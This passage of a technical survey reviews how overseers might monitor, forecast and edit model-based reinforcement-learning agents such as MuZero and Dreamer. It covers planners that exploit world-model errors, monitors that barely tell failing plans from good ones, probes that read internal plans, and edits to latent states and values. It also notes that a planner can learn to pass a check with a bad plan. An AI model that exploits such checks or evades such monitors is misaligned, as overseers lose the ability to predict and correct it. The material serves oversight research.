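The appendix lists only ten random seeds for Breakout, so those averages may come from fewer than 20 agents.

The first test used the agent's own behaviour, which should be the easiest case because the model was trained on it. The errors were close to zero over a few steps but grew steadily with the horizon, even though every horizon tested was within the number of steps unrolled in training. MuZero's model is therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy it learned from.

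For the second test, He and colleagues took every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two games, or 256 sequences per state in each game. They ranked these by how likely the agent was to choose them. The error was larger for less likely sequences in all three games and throughout training. This trend seemed to strengthen with training, possibly because the agent's choices became more predictable and unusual sequences disappeared from its data.

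Some of those sequences are plans that no sensible agent would try, so a third test used the same agent's policies from other times in training. Each model was most accurate on the policy from its own point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the better policies that the agent learned later. An overseer who uses such a model to predict what would happen if the agent behaved differently could therefore get a wrong answer, even when the alternative behavior is good. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for different policies to earn different rewards.

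### The policy prior as a guard

Errors on unusual plans matter less if the search seldom visits them, and MuZero's policy prior largely determines where the search goes. To test how much the agent depends on the prior, He and colleagues gave all actions equal prior probability. They also removed the value network and estimated each new node's value by playing random actions inside the model, so that the result depended only on the model. Without the prior, the search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though far less well than the same search with the true environment, and it failed completely in the other two games.

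With the prior restored, search improved on the prior's choices in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than it did with the true environment. In Breakout, it could not beat the prior. He and colleagues then examined the trajectories that the search simulated in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps. With the prior, the search stayed closer to the actions the prior favoured, and the errors along its trajectories were smaller. They conclude that the prior keeps the search where the model is accurate. This direct evidence comes from one early stage of the simplest task, but the ranking of action sequences supports the conclusion in all three tasks.

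Longer searches weaken the guard because the bonus for untried actions keeps growing. For an action with a prior of 0.001, the bonus is about 0.04 after 800 visits to the parent node and about 0.56 after 50,000, on a value scale of 0 to 1. An overseer who lengthens the search to get a more careful plan also sends it into the part of the model with the largest errors.

Errors in the predicted values affect behaviour more when the agent relies more on search to choose its actions. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick and colleagues ran MuZero on eight tasks, scaling scores so that an untrained policy gets 0 and the full agent gets 100. Agents that used search throughout training but then played from the prior alone had a median score of 90.3. In a separate test of fully trained agents, search at play time added 7.4 points, with large gains only in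 9 × 9 Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging a two-jointed pendulum upright. Raising the search to 625 simulations left the median 4.7 points below the agents' normal performance.

*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025), however, finds that when TD-MPC2 controls robots with many joints, much of its locomotion performance comes from planning at play time, because its learned policy lags behind its planner. The values read during planning therefore help decide the action in these tasks. In most of Hamrick and colleagues' tasks, the values in the tree would have little effect on the action, so even correct values would explain little about why the agent acted.

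Hamrick and colleagues also show that a perfect model would not remove the problem. When they gave MuZero the true simulator and replaced its search with breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of the prior, performance collapsed. The simulator was exact, so the errors had to come from the value network. They attribute the collapse to large value errors after actions with low prior probability.

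### Why the best-looking plan is overrated

Even if the value network's errors averaged zero, the plan with the highest estimate would tend to be one whose value is overestimated. Suppose two plans are both worth 0.5, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. The higher estimate is 0.6 three times out of four, so the plan with the higher estimate appears to be worth 0.55 on average. This overestimate grows with the number of plans. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 and every plan is still worth 0.5, the highest estimate averages about 0.65 with 10 plans, 0.75 with 100, and 0.82 with 1,000.

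Now add one better plan, worth 0.6, which the agent follows often and therefore estimates exactly. Against 100 unfamiliar plans worth 0.5, it almost always loses, because the best of them looks worth about 0.75. Someone who checked the value network on a random sample of plans would find that its errors average zero, and would still be misled by the value of the plan that the agent picks. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this the optimizer's curse, or maximisation bias:

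$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a X_a\big] \ \ge\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[X_a\big]$$

where $X_a$ is the noisy estimate for action a.

The bias appears in trained agents too. In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) took Atari agents that had learned action values without a model and let them look ahead with the game's own emulator. In many games the scores fell, sometimes to the level of random play, even though the agents had more information about the future. In one Breakout frame the ball was dropping, and without look-ahead the agent correctly valued moving left most. With one step of look-ahead, the states after every other move had higher estimated values than the state after moving left, because the agent had rarely visited them in training, so it moved right.

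Hallak and colleagues model this with two error sizes: a standard deviation of $\sigma_o$ after the action the agent would normally take first, and a larger $\sigma_e$ after any other. For a full tree with A actions and depth d, the unusual branches gain an unfair advantage of roughly

$$\sqrt{2\log A}\,\big(\sigma_e\sqrt d - \sigma_o\sqrt{d-1}\big) - \tfrac12(\sigma_e-\sigma_o)$$

before discounting. With four actions, a depth of four, and errors of 0.1 and 0.2, this comes to about 0.33, so the usual action has to be better by about that much to win. The formula assumes normal errors and no real differences among the plans that share a first action. Subtracting this advantage from the unusual branches more than doubled the original agents' scores in several games. MuZero averages values within its tree instead of taking the maximum, which should dampen the bias without removing it.

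Planning can also make such errors persist during training. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the returns its learned policy earned. The overestimate was 15% for a simple hopping robot with 4 action dimensions, 231% for a dog with 36, and 746% and 2,159% for two humanoid tasks with 61. TD-MPC2 collects its training data with the planner, which avoids many actions that the learned policy would take, so the data never correct the values of those actions. Keeping the learned policy close to the planner's recorded actions improved both value learning and performance.

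### When a longer search makes the plan worse

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measures model exploitation, where an optimiser finds plans that appear to succeed only because the model is wrong. It tests released world models that are used to plan towards a goal image, including LeWorldModel and DINO-WM, which predicts the features of an existing image network. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal, samples new sequences around those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues ran the current plan in the simulator after every round.

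On the Wall task, where an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms, the plan's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the model's predicted cost kept falling. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that some earlier plan had solved. This failure rate depended on the task. It was between 14% and 68% in seven of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, and at most 8% in the other six. Restricting actions to the range seen in training reduced the rate on Wall to 37% but did not help on a cube-moving task, where the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

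A monitor relying on the model's own predictions could barely have distinguished the failing plans from the successful ones. Tian and colleagues measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a score ranks a random failing plan above a random successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on the cube task. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 and 0.46, because the planner had found actions whose predicted outcomes looked normal. No other novelty score based on the predictions exceeded 0.63.

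Their repair checks the planned actions against the predicted states. A small network, trained on real data, estimates the actions that would lead from each predicted state to the next, and the planner penalizes plans whose actions differ from these estimates. These models predict one state for every five actions, so the network estimates only the sum of the five, which is all that the two states determine. On Wall, success after 30 rounds rose to 76%, while planning time increased by at most 3.1%. The penalty steers the search away from bad candidates for the same problem, which is easier than deciding whether one finished plan is safe. A planner can also learn to pass a check with a bad plan.

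These models have neither MuZero's policy prior nor its averaging, so the figures can't be applied to MuZero, but the mechanism is more general. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes planners that push a world model into regions its training data never covered, and proposes adding the planner's own trajectories to that data. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) concludes that a low predicted cost is not enough to show that a plan reaches its goal.

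### Imagined rewards in Dreamer

Standard Dreamer doesn't search when it acts, but training its actor on imagined returns also optimises against the model. The evidence on DreamerV3 itself is weak. Khassanov (2026), in *When the World Model Lies*, trained it on AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze and almost never receives a reward. After 500,000 steps, the imagined reward averaged 1.5 over five runs, 50 times the 0.03 in recorded experience, and the agent failed the task. With a reward for progress at every step, the difference stayed below 0.05.

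Khassanov proposes the KL divergence between Dreamer's predicted and encoded z as an early warning. It fell from 1.00 to 0.15 during training, and this fall correlated with the gap between imagined and real reward about 50,000 steps later (r = −0.91). But both quantities change steadily, and almost any two such series would correlate strongly. The published averages also show the imagined reward at 50 times the real one after only 100,000 steps, so the ratio didn't grow as the divergence fell. AntMaze gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, so an imagined reward of 1.5 must be either a sum over several steps or an estimate beyond anything in the data. The preprint has one author, and experiments have yet to confirm its prediction that combining three remedies gives a fourteenfold reduction.

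If the gap is real, it could come from the reward predictor or from the dynamics. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) gives a bound on the difference between imagined and real return that keeps these two sources separate. Running the actor's imagined actions in the simulator would help tell them apart. If the robot ended up where the model predicted but received no reward, the reward predictor would be wrong.

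*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026), also by a single author, provides a more thorough case. Its world model simulates a battle game between two teams of five heroes. The model's state stores each unit's position and health explicitly, unlike Dreamer's latent state. The policy learned only inside the model, in imagined episodes of 1,400 steps, compared with 16 in DreamerV3, and Kieto tested it in the real game after every update. Twice, the policy rose to about 30 wins in 60 games and then dropped to between zero and eight within four to six updates. During the collapse, the imagined reward hardly correlated with real wins (r = 0.23), and no other quantity measured inside the model had a correlation stronger than 0.37, positive or negative. Kills and deaths in the real game correlated with wins at 0.84 and 0.82, because the policy was learning to avoid fights. It learned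 this because the model gave too much reward for safe play.

Kieto prevented the collapse with a penalty for moving away from the policy with the best real results, similar to the role of MuZero's policy prior. With this penalty and a model retrained on the policy's latest games, the policy won 421 of 600 games from one side of the map. It never won from the other side, and neither did the built-in opponent when playing itself. The retraining mattered because the original model predicted 1.79 times as many tower falls as actually occurred in the policy's games, although it was accurate on its own training games.

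Exploitation does not always occur. *Dream-MPC* (2026) refines actions by following gradients through a learned model, and on Acrobot its predicted returns were close to the real ones in three runs of ten episodes each. The paper attributes this to the short horizon and to replanning at every step. Dreamer's short rollouts from real states should help in the same way, though results from one task are little evidence for this.

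### Uncertainty as a warning signal

A monitor would be more useful if each value came with an estimate of its own reliability. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, add this to the search tree. "Epistemic" refers to uncertainty that comes from too little data. Each new node stores a variance for its predicted reward and another for its value, and the search passes them up the tree alongside the values. For one simulation ν of T steps, starting at the root,

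$$\mathbb{V}[\nu] = \sum_{j=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{2j}\,\mathbb{V}[\hat R_j] + \gamma^{2T}\,\mathbb{V}[\hat V_T]$$

where $\hat R_j$ is the predicted reward at step j and $\hat V_T$ the value at the last node. Three rewards with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a final value with 0.3 give a total of about 0.35, if the discount is close to 1. Each branch then averages the standard deviations of the simulations through it. Repeated simulations therefore don't shrink the uncertainty, which is the cautious choice because they all use the same networks and may share the same mistake.

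The search then ranks actions by Q + βσ, where σ is the branch's average standard deviation. A positive β makes the agent explore uncertain branches, and a negative β makes it avoid them. With β = −1, a move valued at 0.80 with a σ of 0.30 scores 0.50, and a move valued at 0.75 with a σ of 0.05 scores 0.70, so the search ranks the second higher. A monitor could instead leave the search unchanged and raise an alarm when the chosen move has a high σ.

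Oren and colleagues suggest the cautious use but tested only exploration. Their version of AlphaZero found a correct program in a one-instruction programming language with far fewer samples than ordinary AlphaZero. Their versions of AlphaZero and MuZero also solved a grid task, Deep Sea, that the ordinary agents practically never solve. These results suggest that the σ values help indicate where data are missing. For Dreamer, *DreamerV3-XP* (2025) adds a related signal, the disagreement among several reward predictions, and also uses it for exploration.

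If σ were used to warn of wrong value predictions, it would probably miss two kinds of error. First, the MuZero experiments did not account for the uncertainty about transitions that builds up along an imagined path, where the model's errors accumulate. Second, a common way to estimate uncertainty is to measure how unfamiliar an input is, but in the experiments by Tian and colleagues, the states predicted for failing plans looked familiar. On Wall, the planner had exploited position labels in the training data that disagreed with the images, so part of the problem was wrong data, which a measure of missing data would not detect. Their test could be repeated for σ by carrying out the plan after each stage of the search and checking whether σ is higher for the plans that fail.

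## Do an agent's internal plans reveal what it will do next?

An overseer may be able to use an agent's plan to forecast its next moves even if the plan's predicted value is wrong. The closest thing MuZero has to a plan is the most visited line in its search tree, but the agent searches again after every move, so it may not play the later moves on that line.

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how good such forecasts are in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. They forecast the agent's next five actions, counting a forecast as correct only if all five were right. They also painted a random empty tile blue and forecast whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The colour had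 no effect on the game. If S is the state, A the action, and g is 1 when the agent stands on the blue tile, the two quantities are

$$P(A_{t+1},\dots,A_{t+5}\mid S_t,A_t) \qquad\qquad P\big(g(S_{t+k},A_{t+k})=1 \text{ for some } k\le 5 \mid S_t,A_t\big)$$

The study compared four kinds of agent, each trained for 25 million steps. MuZero ran 100 simulations per move. Thinker, an earlier design by Chung and two co-authors, also has a learned model but learns how to plan with it. DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM) has no world model, but its recurrent network runs several rounds of computation, called ticks, before each move. IMPALA is a standard agent without a model, and it shows no sign of planning.

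For each agent, Chung and colleagues trained two networks to predict its behavior, using up to 50,000 recorded steps of play for training and 10,000 more for testing. The baseline network received only the current state and action, while the other also received part of the agent's internal computation. All agents took their most probable action instead of sampling one, which makes them easier to predict.

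| Agent | What the predictor received | Effect on forecasting five actions | Effect on forecasting the blue tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | The most visited rollout | From 40% to 87% correct | Large gain |
| Thinker | All rollouts and a summary of the search | Gain similar to MuZero's | Large gain |
| DRC | Hidden states at every tick | Moderate gain | No gain |
| IMPALA | The last convolutional layer | Moderate gain | No gain |

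If errors on the five actions were independent, getting all five right 87% of the time would mean getting each one right about 97% of the time, and 40% would mean about 83%. Giving the predictor MuZero's three most visited rollouts instead of one did not help.

Like the vase in the corridor, the blue tile doesn't affect the reward, so training doesn't push DRC and IMPALA to represent it in the layers that choose the action. When Chung and colleagues also gave the predictor IMPALA's earlier layers, its forecasts of the tile improved slightly, probably because those layers still contained information about the tile.

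### Forecasting by simulation

An overseer could also forecast an agent's behaviour by simulating it. Chung and colleagues trained a world model alongside DRC and IMPALA, though neither agent used it. They unrolled the model for five steps with the agent's policy and gave the imagined trajectory to the predictor. These forecasts were better than those based on MuZero's and Thinker's plans, because the model was so close to the real game that the simulated agent behaved almost exactly like the real one. The researchers did not simulate MuZero or Thinker, since each simulated move would require its own search and the model would have to unroll for ten steps instead of five.

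Since a model this accurate may be unavailable outside a small puzzle, they repeated the tests with three kinds of bad model. The first had a quarter of the usual channels in its recurrent part. In one example, it predicted a box being pushed through a wall and lost the blue tile. For the second, the game replaced a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing, which a deterministic model can't predict, and the agent's figure faded from the predicted frames. For the third, the game displayed the agent up to one square away from its true position, and the figure vanished from the predictions.

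When the world model was inaccurate, forecasts of actions generally deteriorated less if they came from plans than if they came from simulation, because the agent still acts on a plan made with a wrong model. If MuZero's model lets a box pass through a wall, the search may send the agent towards that wall, and an overseer can predict this from the plan. A simulated DRC agent, however, receives distorted boards unlike those in its training, and may act differently from the real agent. For the blue tile, neither method was consistently better, because a bad model often mispredicts where the agent will end up.

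This comparison has two weaknesses. Chung and colleagues trained only one agent of each kind per damaged setting. They also compared drops in score, but simulation started from a higher score, so a smaller drop doesn't by itself mean a better forecast.

### Plans that were readable by design

Chung and colleagues replaced the world model in Schrittwieser and colleagues' MuZero with Thinker's, which predicts the raw state of the board at every step of the rollout, and added a penalty on the squared difference between the predicted and true boards. They did this so that the model would keep features that don't affect the reward, such as the blue tile. The change did not hurt the agent's play, and Thinker's architecture led to better play than MuZero's original one.

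An ordinary MuZero's rollout consists of actions, predicted rewards and opaque latent states. The actions are readable in any version because the search stores each branch under the action that leads to it. The action sequence alone may account for much of the rise from 40% to 87%, and if so, the result should carry over to a MuZero with opaque states. Chung and colleagues always gave the predictor the whole rollout, so their experiment can't confirm this. Training a third predictor on the planned actions without the predicted boards would test this.

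The blue-tile result is less likely to carry over. In Sokoban, an overseer could apply the rules to the planned moves and see where the agent would stand. A kitchen has no comparable rules, so an overseer would need a robot's predicted states to know whether its planned movement would knock over a glass. An ordinary MuZero's latent states may omit the glass, as with the vase, or may be hard to read deep in the search tree, as in the decoded Gomoku search. The predictor could take latent states as input without a decoder, as it did with DRC's hidden states, but it could use only the information they contain.

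The 87% is also an average over ordinary play. An overseer mostly wants warning of unusual behaviour, and forecasts could miss every unusual move and still be accurate on average. MuZero's value errors are larger for unusual plans, so the agent may also be more likely to abandon such a plan when new observations arrive. Chung and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for rare actions. They do warn that a false forecast of harm could lead someone to shut down an agent for no reason.

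### Putting a latent plan into words

Chung and colleagues needed a model that predicts the raw board because their simulated agents take the board as input. Dreamer's actor takes latent states, so an observer can simulate the actor entirely inside the world model, but this produces only a sequence of vectors. Barker and Leonetti (2026) introduce a method called Somniloquy in *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*. They train a DreamerV3 agent together with a translator that describes the sequence in words. They argue that a list of planned actions would not be enough, because a robot's plan to wipe a table doesn't show what the robot expects to happen to the objects on it.

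The latent plan is a 16-step rollout that follows the actor's choices. The translator is a transformer with two parts. Its encoder reads the sequence of latent states, h and z joined together, and its decoder writes the description one word at a time. The correct descriptions for training come from a narrator, a program that Barker and Leonetti wrote for each environment. The narrator has access to the simulator's true state and follows fixed rules to describe what happened during a recorded stretch of play. The translator learns to produce the same words from the latent states of that stretch. Its loss joins Dreamer's own:

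$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Dreamer}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}}$$

The weight of 10 makes the translation loss about as large as the reconstruction loss. After training, the agent no longer needs the narrator or the true state.

To test the translations, Barker and Leonetti had the agent imagine a plan and then carry it out in the environment. They compared the translated plan with the narrator's description of the outcome using BLEU-4, which measures how many sequences of one to four words two texts share. They tested 15 episodes at a time at intervals throughout training, with five training runs per environment. Scores were consistently high in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They were somewhat lower and more variable in AI2-THOR, a realistic simulated kitchen where the agent earned rewards for picking up new objects. Crafter was made easier by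 keeping the same map throughout each training run.

BLEU-4 treats all words alike, which is a problem for safety. A 40-word description with one wrong word in the middle would score about 0.93, whether that word is an unimportant adverb or the name of the medicine a hospital robot is about to hand over. An overseer would need a separate score for the objects and events that matter.

When outcomes are random, a single plan can't be expected to match what happens. For this case, Barker and Leonetti built a grid with teleporters that send the agent to one of several places at random. They translated 30 imagined plans from the same starting state, counted how often each outcome appeared in the words, and compared these frequencies q with the true probabilities p:

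$$\mathrm{TVD}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|$$

This total variation distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. With two equally likely outcomes and 30 samples, a perfect model with a perfect translator would score about 0.07 on average because of chance. Barker and Leonetti conclude that the translations captured the true probabilities "somewhat accurately", and leave open whether the remaining gap comes from the model or the translator.

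### Do the words match the plan?

The same ambiguity affects the tests without randomness. A translation can be wrong about the outcome because the translator misread the latent states, or because it correctly described the model's wrong prediction. Barker and Leonetti acknowledge that their test can't distinguish these cases. A high score is still informative, since it requires both the model and the translator to be right most of the time.

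One could measure the translator's own errors by applying it to encoded states from past play, which involve no prediction, and comparing its output with the narrator's text. Any additional errors on imagined states would then come from the model's predictions or from the translator's unfamiliarity with such states.

A stricter test would use a model with a known fault, like the one that predicted boxes would pass through walls. A faithful translator should describe the box passing through the wall. If it instead described the box stopping, it would be filling in what usually happens and hiding the model's error. A related control would train a second translator on only the starting state and the planned actions. If it did just as well, the first translator's descriptions would be little evidence of what the imagined states contain.

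Even a faithful description of an imagined trajectory is only a forecast of what the agent will do, because the standard Dreamer actor doesn't use imagined trajectories when it acts. The test carries out the imagined plan, so it checks whether the model correctly predicted the results of those actions. In normal use, the agent sees a new frame after every step and might act differently. One could measure how often it does by comparing the description with what the agent does when it acts freely, as Chung and colleagues did with MuZero's plans.

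Barker and Leonetti also trained a second version in which the translation loss could not change the latent states, and its translations were about as good. This is encouraging for ordinary Dreamer agents, because it means Dreamer's usual training had already put most of what the narrator described into the latent states, probably through the reconstruction loss. Letting the translation loss shape the states seemed to improve the agent's play in the kitchen and made no significant difference in Crafter. Barker and Leonetti also mention that Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a much larger vision-language model to translate the states of a frozen Dreamer model.

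The translator can describe only what its narrator describes, so, like a probe, it would miss a vase that nobody had thought to label.

Barker and Leonetti also used the translator to set goals. The reward for an imagined state is 1 at the first step where the translation so far contains the requested phrase, such as "go to the red key", and 0 otherwise. They trained a model on 50,000 random steps in a small fixed grid, froze it, and trained four policies entirely in imagination, one per object. After 100 updates, all four policies reached their objects in the real grid every time, and they learned about as well as with a reward predictor trained on the true goals. But a policy trained this way is optimised against the translator as well as the model, so it could get reward by finding states that the translator wrongly describes as success, just as planners exploit errors in a model's predicted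 values. The small grid may have contained few such states.

### Plans in networks without a world model

The moderate gain from DRC's hidden states left Chung and colleagues unsure whether those states contained a plan or just a more convenient description of the board. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a DRC agent trained on Sokoban for 250 million steps. Its memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes could also predict "never" for either.

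The probes did much better than probes trained on the board itself. Their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the grid. The routes grew from both ends, and some changed when they turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the decoded routes became more accurate with each tick of extra computation.

In some levels, the agent starts next to a box and a target at the entrance to a corridor. Pushing the box onto that target immediately would cut off another box and target at the far end. The agent solved at least half of the levels with the shortest corridors without extra computation steps, but it needed three extra steps for corridors of 14 squares. This is what one would expect if it uses the extra steps to extend its plan backwards a few squares at a time.

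To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. If g is the memory at one square and w the probe's direction for an answer such as "right" or "never", the edit is

$$g' = g + w$$

Each test level had a short route and a long one, and the agent normally takes the short one. The edit added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route at every step, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The control used random vectors of similar size. Each table cell gives the success rate over 200 levels, averaged over five probes or five random vectors.

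| Edited plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long way, probe directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent walks the long way, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Agent pushes a box the long way, probe directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Agent pushes a box the long way, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely, so the comparison with them matters more than the raw success rate. Bush and colleagues also used edits to help the agent. It solved none of another 200 corridor levels without extra thinking time, but adding the right directions let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed.

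Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that such a plan can be read without a probe. They studied a DRC network, trained for 2 billion steps, in which 59 of the 96 channels (each with one number per square) hold planned paths. A channel for "box moves right", for example, is strongly active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. Erasing the stored contents of these 59 channels at each step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 random path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels erased.

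Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the channels to change the agent's next action. This worked 86.3% of the time with the box channels, compared with 82.5% for an earlier probe, and 53.2% of the time with the channels for the agent's own movement, compared with 20.7% for the probe. They explain that the probes did worse because the probes' weights also include channels that merely correlate with the plan. The highest score, 99.7%, comes from channels that hold only the next action, so editing those is close to overwriting the network's output and is weak evidence about its plan.

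Because the plan is visible in single channels, researchers could trace how the network builds it. The network's weights extend a path square by square, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along the path and erases it, so that another route can take over. When the researchers forced this activity to be positive in one level, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

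Even when we can read an agent's planned route, we may misjudge why the agent prefers it. Taufeeque and colleagues started a network with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing its last two squares. The network chose the longer one, even though its training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step. It normally picks short routes only because they connect first.

These findings seem at odds with the moderate gain that Chung and colleagues saw. Their DRC agents had much less training, so the plans may have been less developed. A five-step forecast also requires the order of the moves. A map of where each box will go doesn't contain that order, and Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain when their network switches from one box to another. MuZero's rollout is an ordered list of actions.

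Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRC networks that developed similar channels, but both studies mainly examine one architecture and one game. Bush and colleagues also report preliminary signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man.

MuZero and Dreamer might also develop hidden plans of this kind. MuZero played well from the policy prior alone in most of Hamrick and colleagues' tasks. When it does so, any foresight behind its moves must lie in its encoder and prediction networks, and an overseer who reads only the search tree would miss it. Dreamer's memory h, like DRC's, could hold a plan that never appears in an imagined rollout. Researchers could train probes like Bush and colleagues' on either agent, because the training requires only recordings of what the agent later did.

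## Can a latent state or a value be edited, and does the agent act on the edit?

Bush and colleagues redirected their Sokoban agent by editing a memory that feeds directly into the next action. In MuZero and Dreamer, an edit must pass through more steps before it can affect an action, and some edits never affect one.

In MuZero, an edit to the root state lasts for one search. If an overseer edits a robot's root state to represent an open door as locked, the search plans a way around the door, but encoding the next image of the open door removes the edit. A change to the value function's weights also affects the next search and lasts longer, but if training continues, learning from real outcomes would gradually undo it.

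In Dreamer, h carries an edit forward until a frame contradicts and corrects it. An edit about a door the agent has already passed could therefore last longer than one about a door in view.

| What the overseer changes | Effect in MuZero | Effect in Dreamer |
|---|---|---|
| The current latent state | Changes one search, then the encoder replaces it | Can change the next action, and h carries it forward until frames correct it |
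| A value in the search tree | Enters the averages above it, until the search ends | None, since there is no tree at play time |
| The value function or critic | Changes the next search | None until the actor is retrained |
| The policy prior or actor | Changes where the search looks | Changes the next action |
| The part that moves the state forward | Changes every imagined state | A change to the sequence model alters h and so the actions; a change to the dynamics predictor matters only in imagination |

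### One edited value among many

Suppose a MuZero search is choosing between two moves, L and R, with no intermediate rewards and no discounting. It has run ten simulations through each move, with an average value of 0.6 for L and 0.5 for R. The overseer finds that a leaf under L, valued at 0.9, represents a broken vase, and sets its value to 0. The total for L falls from 6.0 to 5.1 and its average to 0.51, so L still leads. Setting a second 0.9 leaf under L to 0 lowers the average to 0.42, and R leads.

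If L leads by g, and the overseer sets m of its n leaves from v to 0, the lead changes hands only when

$$\frac{m}{n} > \frac{g}{v}$$

Here g/v is 0.1/0.9, or about 11%, so changing one leaf in ten is too few and changing two is enough. With 400 simulations under L, the overseer would have to find and change 45 leaves.

The example holds the visits fixed to isolate the effect of averaging, but in a real search they depend on the values. MuZero picks its move by visit count, so an edit made after the last simulation doesn't change the move. If the overseer makes the two edits while simulations are still running, and the policy prior favours neither move, the next five simulations go to R before L gets another, as long as L's average stays at 0.42 and R's at 0.5. Those averages may change, because the search also visits the two zeroed leaves less often, and the other eight average 0.525. As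 more simulations under L go to states like those eight, L can overtake R again, which is the right outcome if the robot can take L without breaking the vase.

A value edit also changes only the states it covers. A simulation that continues past the broken vase adds the value of a later state, which may be high even though the vase is still broken. Editing the predicted reward for the step that breaks the vase avoids this problem, because every simulation that passes through that step includes the reward. If four of the ten simulations under L break the vase, a reward of −0.5 on that step lowers L's average by 0.2, to 0.4.

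The policy prior can also outweigh an edited value. If the prior gives L a probability of 0.95 and R 0.05, and each move's average value stays constant, R's value has to be about 0.31 higher than L's, on MuZero's scale from 0 to 1, for R to receive half of the 50 simulations used in Atari. With the 800 simulations used in board games, it has to be only about 0.08 higher.

Making the edited value extremely low to overcome this can distort the choice between other moves, because MuZero rescales values by the smallest and largest found in the tree. If one leaf is set to −10 while the others lie between 0.4 and 0.9, a difference of 0.1 between two harmless moves shrinks to about 0.009. The prior then largely determines which of them is chosen, regardless of which is better.

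### Retraining Dreamer's actor

*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (Nijjer, 2026) provides evidence on how retraining the actor after correcting the critic might go. Nijjer trained three DreamerV3 agents on four small grid puzzles, one after another, while keeping all earlier experience in the training data. By the end, all three had largely lost the ability to solve the second puzzle, with average returns of 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 against a pass mark of 0.6. This happened even though the critic's average value for states from old puzzles had risen from 0.84 to 0.91, and the reward predictor still distinguished successes in the second puzzle from other steps as well as when the agents first learned it.

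Nijjer then froze the world model and tried to restore the lost skill by training the actor in imagination. Dreamer's standard update did not restore it in any of the three agents within 20,000 updates. One reached 0.84 and fell back to 0.38, one dropped to 0 and got worse at another puzzle, and one never exceeded 0.57. Nijjer also tried having the actor imagine many trajectories, scoring them with the frozen reward predictor and critic, and training the actor to imitate the best quarter. This restored the skill in all three agents, after 2,000, 3,500 and 7,500 updates.

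If the result carries over, correcting a critic and then running the standard update may not be enough, and imitating trajectories that the corrected critic scores highly may work better. However, Nijjer tested whether agents could recover a skill they once had, whereas an overseer would usually want behaviour that the agent has never shown. The preprint has one author and covers three agents on one kind of puzzle. The standard update doesn't always fail, since the agents originally learned each puzzle through it.

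Nijjer's first rule for scoring imagined trajectories kept adding predicted rewards and values after a trajectory had ended. In one puzzle, 99.7% of trajectories ended within the 15 imagined steps. An overseer who corrected the critic only for states that can really occur would leave the values after the end uncorrected, and this rule would still count them.

Further training can also make an old edit useless. When Nijjer froze the actor while the world model kept learning, the actor's performance on the first puzzle fell to 0, 0 and 0.07 because its latent inputs had changed. A direction found by probing the latent states could go out of date in the same way. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies Dreamer-type agents that keep learning at test time, and any edit stored for such an agent would need regular rechecking.

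### Shifting a state along a probe's direction

Moving a latent state in the direction of a linear probe's weights raises the probe's output, such as its estimate of a ball's position. The open question is whether the model then behaves as though the ball had moved.

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, tried this on a world model trained on Atari games. The study covers two models. IRIS turns each frame into 16 discrete codes (tokens) and uses a ten-layer transformer to predict the tokens that follow. DIAMOND generates the next frame by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Zhang recorded both models' internal activations on 10,000 frames each of Breakout and Pong, took the true positions from the game's memory, and trained linear and nonlinear probes on every layer. The table gives the best layer's R² for Breakout.

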